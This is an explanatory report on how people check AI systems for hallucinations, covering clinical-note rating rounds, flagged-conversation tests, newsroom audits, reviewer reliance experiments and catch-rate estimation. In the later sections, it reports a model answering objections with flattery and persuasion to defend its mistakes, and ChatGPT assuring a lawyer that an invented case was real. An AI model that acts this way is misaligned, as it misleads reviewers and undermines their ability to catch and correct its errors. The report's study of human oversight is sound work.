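Suppose the people who labelled the council's 400 answers had seen the judge's verdicts, and so sided with the judge on half of the answers where they would otherwise have disagreed. The share of answers that only the judge flagged would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the share that only the person flagged would fall from 2% to 1%. Prediction-powered inference would then give 10.5% instead of 9%, which is further from the truth. The estimate would also look more precise, because people and the judge would appear to agree more, and the standard error would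 fall from 1.35 points to about 1.0.

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in *PrivacyAlign*. Their annotators decide whether each of two messages from an AI agent leaks private information or omits something relevant, and must submit their labels and an explanation before they see any AI analysis. The analysis lists what each message contains without judging whether either is at fault. Annotators can then revise their labels, which lets them correct oversights without the analysis influencing their first decision.

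The same order would suit fact-checking, although a missing source is harder to list than a leaked detail. A team could calibrate its judge with the labels raters gave before seeing the analysis, then show raters the judge's evidence when they settle disagreements. If the team kept both sets of labels, it could also measure how often the analysis changed a rater's mind, and an expert could check a sample of the changes to see whether the new labels were better.

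## Field studies: human checking of systems in use

Once a system is in use, people mostly deal with its errors either by rating a sample of its outputs and revising the system, or by reviewing each output before anyone relies on it. Much of the evidence on both methods comes from companies that studied their own products or staff, and some comes from simulations of real work, with mock patients or scripted customers.

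### Eighteen rounds of clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, describe 18 rounds of rating and revision at Tortus AI, a company whose software drafts notes of medical consultations. In a typical round, GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript and marked every unsupported sentence and every relevant detail the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements, and the developers used the results to decide what to change next.

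These raters worked under fairly good conditions. The 50 doctors had to pass a test on the instructions before starting, and the software highlighted the parts of the transcript closest to the text they were checking. They earned £5 per note, so two sets of labels for all 450 notes would have cost about £4,500, plus the senior clinicians' time. Their check measured only faithfulness to the transcript, not factual accuracy.

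The doctors found 191 hallucinations in 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if the errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The doctors classed 84 of the 191 as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if not corrected.

These totals combine good and bad versions of the system, so the comparisons between rounds are more informative:

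| Rounds | What the developers changed | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | The model listed facts from the transcript before writing the note | Major: 4 → 25; minor: 5 → 29 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| 3 and 8 | New template and style instructions | Major: 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| 6 and 11 | New instructions for notes in a structured format | Total: 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

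Omissions clearly fell in the last two comparisons, but the evidence that hallucinations fell is weak. Asgari and colleagues describe the change from 4 major hallucinations to 1 as a 75% reduction, but it involves only five errors. If each error were equally likely to come from either prompt, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. Round 8 had slightly more hallucinations than the company's original prompt in round 1, though most were minor.

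Round 8 was also one of the two best rounds that Asgari and colleagues picked out, which makes luck a more likely explanation. The 17 rounds other than round 5 averaged about 3.5 major hallucinations each. If all 17 had the same underlying rate, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one round had no more than one major hallucination. The comparisons also reused the same transcripts, which is fair to both prompts but lets developers fit their instructions to those particular conversations. They would have to test the best prompt again on new consultations to find out whether it was really better.

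The study doesn't separate the doctors' contribution from the developers', because every version had doctors' labels and there was no comparison with developers who worked without them. One successful prompt included instructions to preserve quantities and to include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. The developers may have drawn these instructions from the doctors' labels, but an experienced developer might have thought of them anyway.

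Round 5 is better evidence that the doctors helped. Having a model list the facts before it wrote a note produced six times as many hallucinations, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution. The company saw this in the doctors' labels and rejected the change. Rejecting bad changes may therefore have prevented more errors than the new prompts did. However, round 5 had more than two hallucinations per note, so an automated judge or one doctor reading a few notes might also have caught the problem.

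To isolate the doctors' effect, a company could give two teams of developers the same starting prompt and amount of time. One team would see doctors' labels after each round, and the other would see an automated judge's labels. Doctors would then check the notes that each team's final prompt produced from new consultations, without knowing which team's prompt had produced each note. A third team that saw no labels would show how much developers can improve the prompt without feedback.

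Asgari and colleagues conclude that the best versions of their system made fewer errors than people do. They cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note, but they compare these figures with only the major errors in their own notes. With minor omissions included, their notes left out about 3.4 details each in round 8 and 2.2 in round 11, which is still fewer than four but a much smaller advantage. Notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts for the study contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus, so an independent replication would be valuable.

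Other studies of medical summaries often provide less evidence about safety. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 of them by Bednarczyk and colleagues. Only two tested a system on data from outside institutions or populations, and only one analysed risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, which is too wide a range for a hospital to use to predict the rate for its own notes.

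### Conversations that users had flagged

ChatGPT's users can supply far more reports of errors than 50 doctors can. OpenAI has reported improvements on its test of user-flagged conversations for several models in 2026. It also runs a separate test on questions about medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) give results for both:

| New model | Reduction on flagged conversations | Reduction on medicine, law and finance |
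|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web search | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 37.3% | 52.5% |

The figures for GPT-5.3 Instant are reductions in the hallucination rate compared with earlier models, and those for GPT-5.5 Instant are reductions in false claims compared with GPT-5.3 Instant.

A test made of flagged conversations can exaggerate improvement because it includes questions that an older model is known to have got wrong. Suppose an old model and a new one answer the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 100 wrong, including 50 that both get wrong, so they are equally accurate. But on a test made of the 100 questions the old model got wrong, the old model fails all 100 and the new one fails only 50, so the new model appears to have halved the error rate. A test made of the new model's failures would favour the old model by the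 same amount.

The bias is smaller if many of the flagged conversations come from other models. Suppose 30% come from the old model in the comparison, which fails all of them again, while the new model fails half. On the other 70%, both models fail half. The old model's error rate is then 65% and the new one's is 50%, an apparent reduction of 23% even though the models are equally good. OpenAI says the conversations for its GPT-5.5 test came from users of its "prior models", but the system card's section on the test doesn't give the number that came from GPT-5.4, the model used for comparison.

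A model can also, by chance, answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so the old model would probably get some of the flagged questions right if it answered them again. A comparison should therefore use new answers from both models, rather than the old answers users complained about. This removes the effect of chance but not the effect of each model having its own weak spots.

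The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, makes the same criticism but expects the advantage for a new model to be small. The table gives some support to this view. If selection explained most of the improvement, the reductions should be larger on the flagged conversations than on the medicine, law and finance questions, but they are smaller in all three rows. The flagged questions may be harder to improve on, though, and OpenAI doesn't explain in these announcements how it chose the medicine, law and finance questions.

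OpenAI describes the flagged conversations as especially prone to hallucination, and its finding that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's suggests how difficult they are. Taken literally, the figure means that at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23% increase on any higher share would exceed 100%.

The measured improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. Some of this gap would appear even if both models made the same number of claims. If each response contains ten independent claims and the share of false claims falls by a third, from 10% to 6.7%, the share of responses with an error falls from 65% to 50%. That is a reduction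 of only 23%, because many responses that used to have several errors still have at least one.

OpenAI reports a 37.3% reduction in false claims for GPT-5.5 Instant but doesn't say how many claims the model made in total. It also says the new model's responses are tighter, so some of the reduction could come from shorter answers. A model that makes a third fewer claims with the same accuracy will make a third fewer false ones. Users would still see fewer falsehoods, but they might also get less information.

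These announcements show that people's reports can supply a demanding test. They leave open whether the reports made the models more accurate, because OpenAI doesn't compare a model improved using the reports with one improved without them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant reflects user feedback, but that passage is about tone, relevance and conversational flow.

### Audits by journalists

An auditor can avoid some of this bias by choosing the questions before seeing which ones a model gets wrong. In February 2025 the BBC published an audit in which its journalists rated four AI assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. That October, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger audit by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. It found a significant problem in 45% of answers.

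Journalists also marked answers down for faults such as poor sourcing or missing context, so these percentages aren't hallucination rates. In the larger audit, 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. The two audits' overall figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covered many more countries and languages.

The BBC's own results improved between the audits, but developers updated their assistants during that time and would have done so without the audits. The broadcasters could only publish the ratings, not change the systems. Publishing half the questions and keeping a similar half secret would better test an audit's effect. If errors fell equally on both halves, general improvements would be a likely explanation. A larger fall on the published half would suggest that developers had responded to the audit, though perhaps only by fixing those particular answers.

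### Reviewing a draft answer

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested human review with 34 employees of their own company, IBM. Each participant completed eight tasks, 272 in total. In each task, they read a conversation between an employee and a human resources adviser, a reference document averaging about 555 words, and an AI's suggested reply to the employee's last question. They could use, edit or replace the suggestion. The replies were meant to be training data for a chatbot, but the task was much like checking a draft before sending it to a customer.

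Four of the eight AI suggestions contained hallucinations. The researchers scored participants' final replies using six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. Replies averaged 5.77 when the suggestion was correct and 4.34 when it contained hallucinations. Participants used at least some of the AI's text in 92% of tasks with correct suggestions but only 13% of those with hallucinated ones.

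If using the AI's text counts as accepting it, a false acceptance rate of 13% is low compared with the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which people failed to recognise 71% of minor hallucinations as false. The IBM employees had a short document containing the relevant information and were told to check the AI's suggestion against it. The result is encouraging for systems that answer from a company's own documents, but less informative about questions for which a reviewer would have to find the evidence.

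However, some people who rejected the AI's text still wrote poor replies. Even if every participant who used hallucinated text had scored zero, those replies would account for only about 0.8 of the 1.43-point difference in average quality, so much of the difference must have come from replies in which people had rejected the AI's text. Some people who rejected a correct suggestion copied long passages from the reference document without properly answering the question. The usual formula for human review assumes that reviewers add no mistakes of their own, which was not true here.

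The difference may also have come partly from the questions. Every participant saw hallucinated suggestions on the same four questions, which may have been harder than the others. One asked how many days of maternity leave the employee would get, and the correct response was to say that the adviser didn't know and refer the employee to a manager. Someone working without AI might also have struggled with that question. A stronger experiment would give one group a correct suggestion, a second group a hallucinated one, and a third group no suggestion for the same question.

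### Steps that make people think first

Ashktorab and colleagues also tested three "cognitive forcing functions", steps designed to make people think before they accept a suggestion. One required participants to write their own reply before they saw the AI's. Another showed them the reference document before the rest of the task. The third highlighted sentences in the document that resembled the suggestion. Each participant tried one of these methods, in half of their tasks.

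None of the three methods significantly reduced the harm from hallucinations. Only about 11 people tried each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Better highlighting might also have worked, since the highlighting tested was unreliable. One participant complained that it rarely marked the passage containing the answer.

Still, some replies show how the methods could fail. One participant, asked about benefits after retirement, first wrote that they didn't have the information. After seeing the AI's suggestion, they replaced this with its unsupported claim that the employee had to sign up for a new employer's benefits. Writing a reply first let the participant compare it with the suggestion, but it didn't make them trust their own answer more.

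Other participants combined correct and incorrect information. When asked about booking a hotel for personal travel, the AI wrongly said that the employee could use a company credit card. One participant's reply kept this sentence and added the correct rule, to use a personal card. A team that recorded only whether reviewers found the correct information would count this as a success, although the employee would receive contradictory advice.

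People who had to write their own reply first may also have relied more on the AI when that step was absent. They used its text in 61% of tasks without the step, compared with 42% for the highlighting group in tasks without highlighting, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that the extra work may have made participants want to save effort later. They recommend using such steps only when the AI isn't highly confident, but this wouldn't help with errors that the AI makes confidently.

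### Reviewers who rarely see an error

Half the suggestions in the IBM experiment were wrong, which gave participants a good reason to stay alert. Errors are rarer in most real work. Suppose 20% of a system's responses contain an error and reviewers accept 13% of those faulty responses. About 2.6% of all responses then reach users with an error. If a better model lowers the error rate to 5%, but reviewers become less careful and accept 60% of the faulty responses, 3% of all responses reach users with an error, slightly more than before.

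These figures are invented, but the concern is common. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that people may stop checking facts if AI is right often enough. It also describes a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If so, an employer might help more by checking a sample of its reviewers' work than by adding another warning to the screen.

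Checking also takes time, which can cancel out the time AI saves. Asking the same model whether its answer is correct is quick, but can make matters worse. In a Harvard study reported by Axios, professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more its replies used persuasive techniques such as flattery to defend the answer. A reviewer who looks for evidence elsewhere at least avoids this pressure.

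In the right conditions, people may be able to use imperfect drafts without producing worse work. Axios describes a 2026 study at the Yale School of Medicine in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI-generated drafts. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, even though the drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Two-thirds of the students found the drafts helpful as a starting point.

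These students had their own notes to compare with the AI's, which probably made missing details easier to notice. A doctor who reads only the AI's draft would have to remember what it left out. So the result is better evidence for using AI to revise notes that people wrote than for having people approve notes that AI wrote. It also doesn't show how many false statements the students caught, since a note's overall quality can stay the same when one error is removed and another is added. 21% of the students thought the tool might reduce their ability to learn to write a good note, which could make them worse reviewers later.

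### Errors that got past review

Some of the best-known evidence about human review comes from its failures. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm after they submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a reply that it was. A search of a legal database would have been a much better check. Courts have since dealt with many other filings containing invented citations.

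Journalists and authors have made similar mistakes. Axios reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, and that a reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotes that AI had made up. Both writers knew the subject and had professional reasons to check their sources, so expertise and a reputation to protect are evidently not always enough to prevent these errors.

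But these cases can't show how often human review works, because a lawyer who removes an invented citation before filing a brief doesn't appear in any list of failures. The number of known cases depends on four things:

known cases = N × e × f × d

N is the number of drafts that lawyers prepare with AI, e is the share that contain an invented citation, f is the share of those that pass the lawyers' review, and d is the share of the resulting filings that someone later discovers and reports. Very different values can produce the same list:

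| Drafts (N) | With an invented citation (e) | Passed by lawyers (f) | Later discovered (d) | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 80% | 50% | 100 |

Lawyers catch 80% of the bad drafts in the top row and 20% in the bottom row. A longer list next year wouldn't prove that lawyers had become careless, because more of them might be using AI, or judges and opposing lawyers might be checking citations more often.

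Invented citations are also unusually easy to check, because a lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it. Lawyers might therefore catch most invented cases but miss many misleading descriptions of real ones, and those descriptions are less likely to cause a scandal if they reach the court.

### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

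An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in their normal work. A law firm might insert a false citation into one draft in fifty, record whether the reviewer notices it, and remove any missed citation before the draft leaves the office. Airports test luggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers caught 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones and be rare enough that reviewers didn't become unusually alert.

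Another method needs no planted errors. Two people review the same documents independently, and the team compares what they find. If the first finds A errors, the second finds B, and they have M in common, then the estimated total is

total errors ≈ A × B / M

Suppose one doctor finds 12 hallucinations in a set of notes and another finds 10, including 8 that the first also found. The estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so they have probably missed about one. The first doctor's estimated catch rate is 80% (12 of 15), and the second's is 67%.

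Asgari and colleagues had two doctors read each note, so this method might work on their existing data. However, it assumes that the errors one doctor finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. This increases the overlap, so the method underestimates how many errors remain. Researchers could check for this by planting errors, provided some were as hard to notice as the ones both doctors would miss.
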